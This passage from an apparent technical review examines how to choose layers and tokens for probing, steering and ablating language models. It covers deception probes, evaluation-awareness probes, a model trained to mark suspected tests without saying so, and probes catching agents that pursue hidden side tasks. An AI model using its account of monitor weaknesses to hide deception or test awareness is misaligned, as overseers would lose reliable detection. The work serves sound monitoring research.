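Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether Boxo and colleagues' preferred depth also works for other lies. They probed Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at 20% and 66% of its depth, choosing the deeper layer because of the earlier study. They trained the probes on direct fabrications from the DolusChat dataset and tested them on four other sets of lies.

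The table gives AUROC for three linear probes at both depths. The response probe averages over the tokens of the model's answer. The follow-up probe reads the last token after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and a pre-written "No". The matched probe reads the same token but is trained on one half of the test set and scored on the other.

| Lie | Response probe, 20% / 66% | Follow-up probe, 20% / 66% | Matched probe, 20% / 66% |
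|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.54 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.43 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

For the response probe, the deeper layer is better on two sets, much worse on the third and no different on the fourth. The average over the four sets barely changes, from 0.485 to 0.46, so anyone looking only at the average would miss the effect of depth.

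Depth makes little difference to the matched probe (at most 0.07). The follow-up and matched probes read the same token, so the gap between them comes from the training data. The model's activations distinguish these lies from honest answers at both depths, but a direction learned from fabrications usually doesn't. The matched probe's high scores don't prove that the model has a general representation of lying, because a probe trained on one set can use any difference in topic or wording between the lies and honest answers in that set.

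An AUROC of 0.14 means that the response probe ranks lies below honest answers 86% of the time. Reversing its sign would give 0.86, but an operator would need labelled examples of this kind of lie to know to reverse it. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to fabrications. A simpler explanation is that the probe detects something that accompanies fabrication, such as confident detail, which a denial of knowledge lacks. Either way, moving the probe from 20% to 66% of depth doesn't help.

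The best depth also depends on which lies the probe was trained on. Averaged over the four test sets, training on omissions worked best at 20% of depth and training on exaggerations at 66%. Moustafa and colleagues did no significance tests, and two depths are too few to show the shape of a curve. Still, a difference as large as 0.64 against 0.31 is a good reason not to adopt a "best layer" from a study of different lies.

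### Test awareness and errors at every layer

A flat curve can also mean that a probe makes the same mistake at every layer. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) trained linear probes to tell tests from ordinary use at ten layers between 8 and 31. When ordinary-use prompts were rewritten in the format of a benchmark, the standard probes labelled more than 94% of them as tests at every layer. The probes had learned to recognise the format, which was readable at all ten layers, so choosing a different one of these layers would not have solved the problem. Probes trained on paired prompts classified by context instead.

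*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares six probes trained on different datasets, each at its own best layer. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.829 at layer 24, and the worst had 0.642 at layer 71. This gap is more likely to come from the training data than from depth, because layer 71 was the weakest probe's best layer, so that probe did no better at layer 24. The paper instead takes the gap as a sign that earlier layers encode test awareness more distinctly.

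Labels can matter as much as the choice of examples. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into the written reasoning of Gemma-2-9B-IT and probed all 42 layers to predict whether the model would ignore, correct or follow the error. Accuracy was 99.9% with labels based mainly on keywords, but the same kind of probe on the same activations scored 75.0% when a language model relabelled the examples. The keyword labels had partly reflected how the researchers inserted the error. By comparison, leaving out one of the three token positions the probe read changed accuracy by at most 1.8 points.

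### The bias from picking the best layer

When a layer is chosen because it has the highest score, that score tends to overstate the probe's accuracy, even if the probes and labels are sound. Suppose a model has 48 layers, a probe is truly 80% accurate at each of them, and every measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 3 points. The highest of 48 such errors averages 2.23 standard errors, or about 7 points, so the top-scoring layer will appear about 87% accurate. Readers may also mistake that layer's position for a finding, when it is due only to chance.

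In practice the bias is smaller, because errors at different layers are correlated. An unusually hard test example tends to lower every layer's score, which doesn't help one layer beat another. If the errors at any two layers have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain from picking the winner is

$$3 \times 2.23 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

points. For ρ = 0.9, this is about 2 points instead of 7.

Researchers can remove this bias by choosing the layer on a validation set and reporting its accuracy on a separate test set. In the example, the chosen layer would score about 87% on the validation set and, on average, 80% on the test set. If the probe will be used on new kinds of text, the test examples should also come from a different source, because a random split of one dataset leaves the same wording, format and topics in both sets.

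*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) fits a probe at each layer of many models and uses the same prompts to set the probes' thresholds and to score them. The threshold doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. But picking the layer with the highest AUROC on those prompts would inflate the reported AUROC, slightly more so in deeper models because they have more layers to choose from. If the layers' AUROCs had independent errors of 3 points, the inflation would be about 1.4 points greater with 80 layers than with 24. This could add a little to an apparent trend with model size.

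The same bias affects choices other than the layer. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a "§" to its answer when it takes a prompt to be a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. They checked whether several tools could predict the symbol from earlier activations. One was an activation oracle, a copy of the original model trained to answer questions about an activation vector.

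Donnelly and colleagues tried 18 versions of the oracle's question, varying the depth of the vector, the wording and the order of the options. The best version had a median AUROC of 0.632 over four datasets. With the oracle's special training switched off, the best version for the untrained copy scored 0.580, so the apparent benefit of training was 0.05. When both were tested on the trained oracle's best version, the apparent benefit was 0.27, because the untrained copy scored only 0.362 on it.

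### Reading just past a peak

If a concept's direction is still turning at its peak, a slightly later layer might give a better probe. *Geometric Evolution Maps* tests this idea with the handoff layer, its name for the first layer after the region around a peak. For each of the 493 concept-model pairs, it compares removing the concept's direction at every region's handoff layer with removing it at every region's peak. The better direction is the one whose removal leaves less separation between the classes at the last layer. By this measure, the handoff layers did better in 341 of the 493 pairs, or 69%.

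But a handoff layer is never shallower than its peak, and a later intervention leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept, whether or not the direction has stopped turning. Henry therefore compared each handoff layer with another layer at nearly the same depth. The handoff layers did better in only 263 cases, or 53%, which is no better than chance across the 29 models (p = 0.46). Most of the original gain therefore comes from the handoff layer's depth rather than from waiting until the direction has settled.

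An earlier control had produced a very different result: removing the direction at the handoff layers worked better than removing it at the control layer in 361 of 382 cases, with an average advantage of 42 points. But Henry had removed the direction at an average of 2.57 handoff layers per case and at only one control layer. The handoff layers were also deeper, at an average depth of 64% compared with 36% for the controls. The advantage disappeared when the controls matched the handoff layers in both number and depth.

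The better control also has a weakness, because in 453 of the 493 cases at least one control layer lay inside a region. This happened because the last region always ends at the network's last layer, which leaves no later layer for comparison. Both versions also judge a direction by the effect of removing it rather than by its accuracy in a monitor. A more practical test would fit probes at the peaks, the handoff layers and the depth-matched layers, and compare how well they classify new texts.

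### Combining several layers

Reading several layers avoids having to bet on one peak, and lets each layer have its own direction. The simplest way is to fit a probe at each layer and average their scores. How much this helps depends on how different their errors are. If K probes each separate the classes by d standard deviations, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average separates the classes by

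$$d\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}}$$

standard deviations. Six probes with d = 1 each have an AUROC of 0.76. Averaging them raises it to 0.96 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.78 if the correlation is 0.8. Neighbouring layers are therefore poor partners, and widely spaced ones are usually better.

A single probe can also take the concatenated activations of several layers as input, which lets it subtract one layer from another. With opposite weights on layers 10 and 20, for example, the probe calculates $w\cdot(h_{20}-h_{10})$, which depends only on what layers 11 to 20 have added to the residual stream. A fact that was already present at layer 10 and stayed unchanged cancels out. However, the extra weights make the probe easier to overfit.

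Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, choose layers one at a time. After picking the first, they add the layer that best explains the remaining errors, penalizing layers that largely repeat information already selected. The method consistently beat standard alternatives, including using the last layer alone, and improved results more in deeper models. They tested it on general tasks with text, images and other data, so the results only indirectly support combining layers in a deception monitor.

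*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trains probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled for whether the model says something it has reason to believe is false. All the probes use six layers spread evenly between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. The simplest probes score each layer separately and average the scores, leaving out any layer with a training loss above 0.6. Since guessing on balanced labels gives a loss of about 0.69, this rule drops layers that do little better than guessing. The rule uses only training data, so it doesn't bias the test results. The most flexible probe is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and then across layers.

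Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on AI agents told to pursue a hidden task alongside the user's. After each action, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested, and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". Their strongest probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a collection of such tasks, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the text of the agent's actions. On BashArena, another collection, the AUROCs were 0.980 and 0.976.

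These probes transferred well to a new kind of data, but the results don't show how much of that came from combining layers. Performance also improved as the training set grew, and the stronger probes used many tokens. In Moustafa and colleagues' study, by contrast, training on a mixture of three kinds of lie never gave the best result, but they used only 1,000 examples. A large, varied dataset may make a general probe possible, and using several layers may then improve it. Comparing the six-layer probes with the best single layer, chosen on validation data, would separate the effect of combining layers from the effect of the dataset.

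### Choosing the token

A probe at the right layer is of little use if it reads the wrong token. In a chat model, the user's instruction is followed by a few formatting tokens that mark the start of the model's reply, and researchers conventionally read the last of them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that harmfulness is readable mainly at the last token of the instruction, and refusal at the formatting tokens after it.

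Ordinary training data can't easily separate harmfulness from refusal, because models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones. Separating them requires harmful requests that a model accepts or harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao and colleagues report that a model may internally represent an instruction as harmless and still refuse it. Their experiments also support the distinction by changing the model's activations. They found that adding the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal even though the model still represents the instruction as harmless.

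A probe at the end of the prompt might mostly detect upcoming refusal. For a monitor, this matters most during a jailbreak, when a model complies with a harmful request, because the probe might miss the request even if the model had represented it as harmful a few tokens earlier. The end of the prompt is still a sensible place to predict behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) predicted how Llama 3.3 70B would respond from its activations before it began to write, with 87% cross-validated accuracy.

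The last token of an instruction can be a question mark, a full stop or a word, and this can distort a probe's readings at that token. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of this token explained the readings along the harmfulness direction. If harmful examples more often end in one token and harmless examples in another, a probe can score well by recognising the ending. The readings probably also contained other information, because they still agreed fairly well between models trained on the same data (a correlation of 0.74) after the study subtracted the average for each final token. Giving both classes the same endings would be a cleaner solution than subtracting averages.

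Donnelly and colleagues compared probes at 11 positions in prompts and responses. They chose the layer for each probe and position using separate labels from the original model. The best position was just before the model starts to reason. There, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.794 on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, compared with 0.640 at the start of the reasoning. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning questions, another probe dropped from 0.931 to 0.427 between the same two positions. This drop is weak evidence about test awareness, however, because whether a BBH prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make" alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

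### When a probe finds nothing

Even at the best position, Donnelly and colleagues' best probe had a median AUROC of only 0.661 over four datasets, and on two of them it was no better than guessing. They fitted all the probes on the original model and applied them to the retrained one, to imitate a monitor that doesn't know what the symbol means. The low scores show that these probes are unreliable, but the retrained model may still represent test awareness, since training may have changed the direction that represents it or the probes may have learned the wrong cues. Fitting new probes on the retrained model, with the symbol as the label, would help distinguish these explanations.

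The estimated direction for a concept can also be poor even when probes detect the concept easily. *Geometric Evolution Maps* reports that in Gemma-2-2B, probes trained on half of the text pairs classified the other half with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.999. Removing the direction between the class averages left the score almost unchanged, at about 0.95, whereas in GPT-2 the same operation reduced it from 0.995 to 0.64. Anyone relying on that direction alone in Gemma could have concluded that the concept was barely present.

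A failure to detect hidden goals can depend on the probe used. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe an earlier study in which probes failed to detect models that lied about a goal they had been trained to pursue. In the same setting, their own probes distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997. Their probes also separated two models that gave the same denial, one lying and the other telling the truth, with an AUROC of 0.995.

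A low probe reading at one layer is weak evidence that a model doesn't represent a concept. The evidence is stronger if probes trained on closely matched examples also fail at other layers and tokens, if nonlinear probes fail too, and if the same procedure succeeds on a concept known to be present. If a probe succeeds at a later layer, the information must have been somewhere in the earlier layer's full state.

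A direction with a low reading can also still affect the model. One of Donnelly and colleagues' directions predicted the symbol no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.485. When they added that direction at six layers, the share of answers with the symbol rose from 5% to 41% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

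## Choosing layers for steering and ablation

The layer where a probe detects a concept most accurately may be a poor place to change the model's behaviour. Steering adds a vector v to a layer's activations h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes their component along a unit vector u, giving h − (u · h)u. The effect of either depends on the later layers, which a probe doesn't test.

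Adding αv to a layer's activations, for a small α, shifts the score of an output token by about α g · v, where g is the gradient of that score with respect to those activations. A probe's weights depend on where the examples' activations lie in that layer, while g depends on how later layers use those activations. Suppose a layer stores a concept c = ±1 in two coordinates, and later layers use only the second. A probe that uses the first coordinate is 100% accurate, but adding to that coordinate has no effect on the output. In other cases, later layers don't use the concept at all, or they rebuild it after an ablation, for example by copying it again from another token position.

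### The Linear Accessibility Profile

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* proposes a way to choose the layer before trying any steering. Its Linear Accessibility Profile relies mainly on the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix $W_U$ to every layer. For N prompts, each with one correct next token $t_i$, the score at layer $\ell$ is

$$A_{\mathrm{lin}}(\ell)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\!\left[\arg\max_v\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_v=t_i\right],$$

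where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output matrix. The score is the share of prompts for which the layer already ranks the right token first when read as if it were the last layer. Guessing scores almost zero, because the right token has to beat every other token in the vocabulary (about 256,000 in Gemma-2-2B).

The profile also includes the probe gap (how much the score improves when a small MLP first corrects the activations) and a measure of how strongly a small random change at the layer affects the output.

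In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ for sums such as "2 + 5 =" was close to zero up to layer 20, then rose to 0.26 at layer 21 and 0.69 at layer 23. Other kinds of prompt showed the same late rise. To test whether the score predicts the effect of steering, the paper took the average activation for prompts with a chosen answer and subtracted the average for prompts with other answers. It then added this difference to the activations of the other prompts and measured how much more probable the chosen answer became.

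In one demonstration, the vector pointed from prompts about London to prompts about Paris. Adding it at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ was zero at layer 13, in the middle of the network, and adding the vector there changed nothing.

#### Predicting which concepts steering can change

The paper uses 25 families of prompts with the same structure to compare concepts fairly. Each family has two possible one-token answers, such as "Europe" or "Asia", "metal" or "wood", and "even" or "odd", with about 88 prompts per answer. Steering results were available for 24 families on Gemma and 23 on each of four other models. The table shows the rank correlation between a family's highest $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ at any layer and its largest steering effect, with the number of families in brackets.

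| Model | All families | Families with a peak above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 (23) | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 (23) | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.84 (14) |

Families with a score near zero inflate the correlations in the first column, because their steering effect is almost always near zero too. Without these families, the correlation stays high in three models but drops to about 0.5 in the other two, where it could be due to chance. The score is therefore most useful for ruling concepts out. On Gemma, for example, the "dangerous or safe" family's score never rose above zero, and steering changed the answer's probability by only 0.001.

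The uniform prompts also matter. Across the paper's original families, which differed in format and number of answers, the correlation was only 0.18.

#### Choosing a layer

Within a single concept, the rank correlation across layers between $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ and the steering effect was 0.63 to 0.92. Part of this correlation comes from depth, since both measures tend to rise towards the output. On Gemma, the correlation was still 0.51 after controlling for depth.

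The next table compares ways of choosing a layer in Gemma. Each figure is the increase in the chosen answer's probability, and "best possible" comes from trying all 26 layers.

| Prompts | Best possible | Highest $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ | Second-last layer | Most accurate probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences, such as days of the week | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Opposites, plurals and past tenses | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
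| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Using the profile to choose the steering layer worked well, but always steering at the second-to-last layer worked almost as well. The profile method also has to exclude the last layer. Otherwise, it selects that layer for geography, where steering achieves only 0.1% of the best possible effect.

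A trained logistic probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. But the chosen answers were rare (3 of 348 prompts for analogies), so if the probe separated prompts with the chosen answer from all the others, always guessing "other" would be right 88% to 99% of the time. The steering results are better evidence that probe accuracy is a poor guide to which layer to steer. Steering at the layer with the most accurate probe gave about 1% of the best possible effect for sequences, although it gave 87% for arithmetic.

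The tuned lens, which fits a correction at each layer, was also worse than the plain logit lens at choosing where to steer. It found the best layer for geography, but the layer it chose for analogies gave only 8% of the best possible effect. A method refitted at each layer is better for detecting whether information is present, but a fixed one can be better for choosing where to steer because it shows whether the information is already in the form that the output matrix uses.

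#### Why the profile works, and where it fails

The paper explains its results by treating the path from the steered layer to the output as roughly linear. If C(h) is the set of token scores that the output matrix gives for h, then

$$C(h+d)\approx C(h)+C(d).$$

Adding d makes a token more likely if d itself gives that token a high score. This approximation leaves out the layers between the intervention and the output, so it should work best near the end of the network. For the continent family in Gemma, the target token ranked third in C(d).

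Parity is the clearest failure. Its $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ reached 0.27, but steering had almost no effect because the target "odd" ranked 13,440th in C(d). The paper also lists gender as a failure, with a probability increase of 0.012, and attributes the small increase to "she" already being about 40% likely. But its table of all the families gives 0.151 for gender, which would be the third-largest effect.

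The paper's account of the middle layers is less convincing. It describes concepts there as present but nonlinearly encoded, because the MLP-corrected score is high while $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ is zero. But $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ uses one fixed matrix, so a concept could score zero even if a linear probe could read it along another direction. The paper also reports MLP-corrected scores above 0.7 at layer 15 for all five original families, but in its own results two of them never exceed 0.65.

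All of these tests use single-token answers. An earlier layer might work better for changing a model's tone or plans over a long response, which is a much broader goal than making one token more likely just before the output.

### Removing a concept near its peaks

Henry predicted that ablation would work best in the middle of the region around a peak in the separation measure S, suppressing the concept most with the least damage to the model's other abilities.

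The results didn't support this. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, the concept's direction persists after the region, and removing it works about equally well at any layer there. Damage to other abilities was lowest in late layers, so the best point came after the region. In Qwen and Gemma models, the choice of layer matters more. The first group also consists of older models, so we can't tell whether the difference comes from how they store concepts. Henry hasn't tested whether you can use a depth curve to tell which kind of model you have before trying an ablation.

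In a larger follow-up with 17 concepts, Henry rates the prediction as partially supported, since the regions were useful places to intervene but their peaks were not reliably the best points.

#### Weak regions and a circular test

Henry also tested the weakest regions, those with scores below 0.05. Across 28 base models and seven concepts, removing the concept's direction in these regions reduced the separation between the classes by at least 20 percentage points in 98% of cases. Removing it at layers more than three away from any peak had an effect this large in only 28% of cases. The size of the contrast depends on the threshold, with weak regions meeting it about 1.7 times as often as distant layers at 5 points and about 20 times as often at 50.

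The test is partly circular, as Henry acknowledges. The direction u runs between the two class averages, so removing it leaves a difference of

$$(\mu_A-\mu_B)-\big(u\cdot(\mu_A-\mu_B)\big)\,u=0.$$

The separation S therefore falls to zero at the ablated layer, whatever the model does with the concept. Only its value at the last layer is informative, and that mainly shows how much of the concept the later layers rebuild. If those layers neither used nor rebuilt the concept, S would stay low to the end and the ablation would look successful.

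The comparison also favours the peaks, because separation is high there and distant layers generally have less to remove. Some networks have no distant layers. In a 12-layer model with peaks at layers 3 and 9, every layer is within three layers of a peak.

A region's score poorly predicts the effect of removing the concept there. Removing it in some high-scoring shallow regions had almost no effect, while removing it in lower-scoring deep ones reduced separation by about 30%. In Pythia-1.4B, removing temporal order reduced separation by 46.5% at layer 4 and 77.5% at layer 12. A later ablation leaves fewer layers to rebuild the concept, and this difference also explained most of the apparent advantage of reading just past a peak.

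A weak ablation result can be misleading. In Gemma-2, removing a single direction had less effect than in most models, but copying in whole activations from another run restored the concept almost completely. The concept is probably spread over several directions, so removing one leaves much of it intact.

#### The behavioural pilot

A less circular test measures how removing a direction changes the model's predictions. In a pilot that removed directions at one layer, the effect on next-token predictions was specific to the concept's direction in 27 of 28 models. But removing the direction at a peak suppressed the concept no more than removing it at a matched control layer. So the directions affect behaviour, but there is no evidence that peaks are the best places to remove them, although the pilot was small and could have missed a modest advantage.

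### Features behind the probe and features behind the output

A model can also represent a concept with largely different components from those it uses to choose its next word. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, which reported the reasoning dip in Gemma-2-2B, tested this with ablations on 50 prompts per concept. For each prompt, Palit and colleagues traced which sparse features contributed to the probe's score and which to the next token. They then removed the features that contributed only to the probe's score, only to the next token, or to both.

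Each cell in the table gives the probe's score after the ablation, followed by the share of prompts whose most likely next token changed.

| Concept (probe's layer) | Original score | Without probe-specific features | Without output-specific features | Without shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (22) | 102.5 | 41.3; 0% | 101.8; 100% | 36.5; 38% |
| Sentiment (21) | 28.3 | −12.1; 0% | 28.7; 100% | 0.6; 30% |
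| Reasoning (15) | −21.4 | −16.4; 0% | −20.9; 92% | −11.2; 17% |
| Truthfulness (14) | 41.9 | 29.8; 25% | 41.8; 100% | 2.9; 67% |

For toxicity, removing the probe-specific features cut the probe's score by 60% and never changed the next token. Removing the output-specific features changed the next token every time but barely affected the score. Someone who ablated the features behind a toxicity probe could therefore see its score fall and wrongly conclude that they had changed what the model was about to write.

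Truthfulness is harder to remove without changing the model's output. Removing its probe-specific features cut the score by only 29% and changed the next token in a quarter of prompts. Removing the shared features cut the score by 93% but changed the token in two thirds of prompts. The model seems to use some of the same components to distinguish true statements from false ones and to produce text.

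Some of this separation follows from the method. Palit and colleagues chose the probe-specific features because they contributed to the probe's score but not noticeably to the next token, so the ablations partly confirm that the tracing worked. Layer order may also contribute, because ablating any output-specific features after the probe's layer can't change its score. For example, a feature in layer 20 can affect the output but not a probe at layer 14. Repeating the test with only features from layers before the probe would remove this effect.

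The output-specific sets were also 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-specific ones. A change in one token is a limited measure of behaviour, because a toxicity feature might not affect the next word but still influence the tone of the following paragraph.

In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the next-token results were similar for toxicity, sentiment and reasoning. Its truthfulness result is uninformative because the probe was only 55.2% accurate and had about 11 specific features to remove.

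#### Where a concept forms

Palit and colleagues compare the layers with nearly the highest probe accuracy and choose the one where the average score of positive examples rises most steeply, which they call the belief layer. They deliberately avoid choosing the layer with the most accurate probe because the residual stream carries information forward, so a concept can be easy to read many layers after the model computed it.

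The steepest rise in the raw score may not mark where a concept forms either, since the score also changes when both classes shift together. For toxicity, the belief layer is 22, but two features in the first layer that respond to insults and slurs already predict much of the probe's score.

### Different dimensions for reading and writing

Nalagatla and colleagues found a related difference between individual dimensions of the residual stream. To read a concept, they look for dimensions whose signs separate its tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. To write it, they take the output matrix's row for each of the concept's words, add the rows together and keep the signs:

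$$\tau_c=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{t\in S_c}W_U[t]\Big).$$

A dimension's importance for reading was almost unrelated to its importance for writing, with a rank correlation of only 0.01 to 0.11, though the two rankings can still share some dimensions by chance. This doesn't prove that the model has separate systems for reading and writing. If the reading dimensions come from a layer well before the output, the rankings could look unrelated because concept directions gradually turn between that layer and the output.

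The two sets of dimensions also behaved differently in experiments. Changing a concept's reading dimensions could suppress the concept but not introduce it. Flipping the signs of about 200 to 500 of these dimensions lowered the scores of the concept's words by an average of 5 to 22, depending on the model. Forcing the same dimensions towards their expected signs had no effect, because most of them already had those signs.

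To introduce a concept, Nalagatla and colleagues added the writing pattern in a band of middle layers, at the input of the matrix that turns attention's results into an update to the residual stream. They stopped adding it once the concept appeared. The models wrote fluent text containing the concept 60% to 77% of the time, as judged by another language model. With the prompt "Yesterday I went to the", Gemma wrote about a supermarket when given a food pattern and about a hospital visit with a sick mother when given an emotion pattern.

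This success in the middle layers is consistent with the failures of steering there in Gemma-2-2B. The earlier experiments added a difference between average activations, which the output matrix couldn't yet decode at that depth, whereas the writing pattern comes from the output matrix itself. It is less clear how the pattern still works after the attention matrix mixes its entries on the way to the stream. Chance is an unlikely explanation, at least in images, because the same method produced the target class every time in a vision classifier, while a pattern of the same size with shuffled signs never did.

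### Following a feature through several layers

Steering at several layers avoids having to find a single best one, but the direction has to change with the layer. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, follow a concept through Gemma 2 2B using a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer. If f is a feature's dictionary vector at one layer, they match it to the feature in the previous layer whose vector $d_k$ points in the most similar direction:

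$$j=\arg\max_k\,(f\cdot d_k).$$

All the vectors have length 1, so the dot product of any two is their cosine similarity. Repeating the match layer by layer gives a chain of related features. Matching adjacent layers is safer than matching distant ones directly, because small changes in a concept's direction add up with depth.

The method also compares each feature with those in the layer's attention and MLP outputs. A close match in the previous layer suggests that the feature carried over, while a close match only in the MLP's output suggests that the MLP created it. When Laptev and colleagues removed a matched earlier feature, the later one often switched off. The effect was weaker when the later feature had more than one active source, so a concept can survive the ablation of one of its sources.

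In one experiment on suppressing talk of advanced physics, researchers started with ten features and traced related ones through the network. They had the model continue a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics and scored the results by (1 − topic presence) × coherence. Weakening the traced features at several layers scored better than weakening only the original ten, and the result depended less on the strength of the intervention. For interventions at a single layer, stronger ones worked best at earlier layers.

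Laptev and colleagues suggest that later layers can repair the damage that an early intervention does to the model's general language ability. Those layers may also rebuild the concept that the intervention was meant to remove. This remains a hypothesis, and the suppression test covered only one topic and one prompt. Strengthening a topic at several layers made it more prominent but could make the text less coherent. Comparing interventions that make the same total change to the activations would show how much of the benefit comes from spreading the change across layers.

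### Moving a speech model's probes without fixing its errors

Speech recognition is a practical test of steering because researchers can count the words a model gets wrong. Models make more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others, and probes can often identify a speaker's group from the activations. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tested whether moving one group's activations towards those of a group with fewer errors would help.

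They used Whisper-medium, HuBERT-large and wav2vec 2.0-large, each with 24 encoder layers. Linear probes identified a speaker's recorded sex or gender with macro-F1 scores (averaged over classes) of 0.92 to 0.94, where guessing would score 0.50. The researchers then changed one layer by adding, at every moment of a recording, a vector pointing towards the lower-error group. The table shows the share of recordings that the next layer's probe assigned to that group, and the change in the percentage of words the model got wrong.

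| Model | Direction | Assigned to target group, before | After | Change in word errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Sex or gender | 5.5% | 99.9% | −0.24 |
| HuBERT | Teens to forties | 17.9% | 98.5% | −0.44 |
| HuBERT | Spanish to English speakers | 2.8% | 47.2% | −0.68 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Male to female | 8.1% | 99.9% | +0.12 |

The largest improvement came with the smallest shift in the probe's reading. It closed only about 8% of the 8.7-point gap between Spanish and English speakers, and it comes from just 36 recordings.

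In wav2vec 2.0, later layers undid the change. At the last layer, the probe assigned 40.6% of the steered recordings to the target group, compared with 39.7% without steering. In Whisper, the shift lasted to the end of the encoder, where steering raised the share from 5.1% to 96.5%, but word errors still barely changed. Whisper's decoder may make little use of this information when choosing words. The group difference could also have other causes, such as recording quality or speaking speed, which a change in apparent gender or accent wouldn't fix.

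Bourrel and colleagues reran 22 settings, most of them chosen because they had looked promising in a wider search. Errors fell in 18, but the 95% interval excluded zero in only nine, and no reduction reached 0.7 points. Because most settings were chosen for their earlier results, even these small reductions are probably slight overestimates.

For sex or gender in Whisper, the most accurate probe was at layer 9, but steering worked best at layer 23. Probe accuracy and steering benefit had almost no correlation across layers (0.004). For age in HuBERT, the most accurate probe was at layer 13 and steering worked best at layer 12, with a correlation of 0.64. Probing first would have narrowed the search for a steering layer in HuBERT, but in Whisper it would have led to a choice 14 layers too early.

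## Do networks work in fixed stages?

If every network did the same kinds of work at the same depths, people could look up the right layer for a deception probe instead of searching for it. The strong version of this idea is that each kind of processing has its own layers, in the same order for every input and every model. The weak version is only that, on average, surface features become readable before abstract ones, and the last layers prepare the output.

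### The pipeline in BERT

Older language software analysed text in separate steps. It labelled parts of speech, then worked out the grammar, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions referred to the same thing. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) probed BERT for eight tasks of this kind and found roughly the same order across its layers.

Each of their probes read a weighted sum of all the layers, and training set the weights along with the rest of the probe. If $s^{(\ell)}$ is the weight on layer $\ell$ and the weights add up to 1, the task's centre of gravity is

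$$\bar E_s=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\ell\, s^{(\ell)}.$$

Parts of speech were centred lowest in the network, followed by constituents (phrases), grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order was generally the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, at similar relative depths.

For some tasks that depend on meaning, though, the weights were nearly uniform. Uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 put the centre at layer 12, so a task can appear to be located in the middle of the network when it has no particular location.

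#### How an average can land in a dip

Two peaks cause a similar problem. Suppose a probe puts a weight of 0.45 on layer 2, 0.10 on layer 6 and 0.45 on layer 10. The centre of gravity is 0.9 + 0.6 + 4.5 = 6, which is the layer with the least weight of the three. A second concept with all its weight on layer 5 has a centre of 5, so it ranks earlier, although the first concept was already readable at layer 2.

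The weights may also be somewhat arbitrary. If layers 2 and 10 hold the same information in the same form, a probe could divide its weight between them in any proportion and work equally well, so its centre of gravity could be anywhere from 2 to 10.

Tenney and colleagues' second measure avoids this by adding layers one at a time. The probe for layer $\ell$ takes that layer and all earlier ones as input, and $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement in its score when layer $\ell$ is added. The "expected layer" is the average layer number weighted by these improvements. If the score rises by 30 points at layer 2 and by 10 more at layer 10, the expected layer is (2 × 30 + 10 × 10)/40 = 4.

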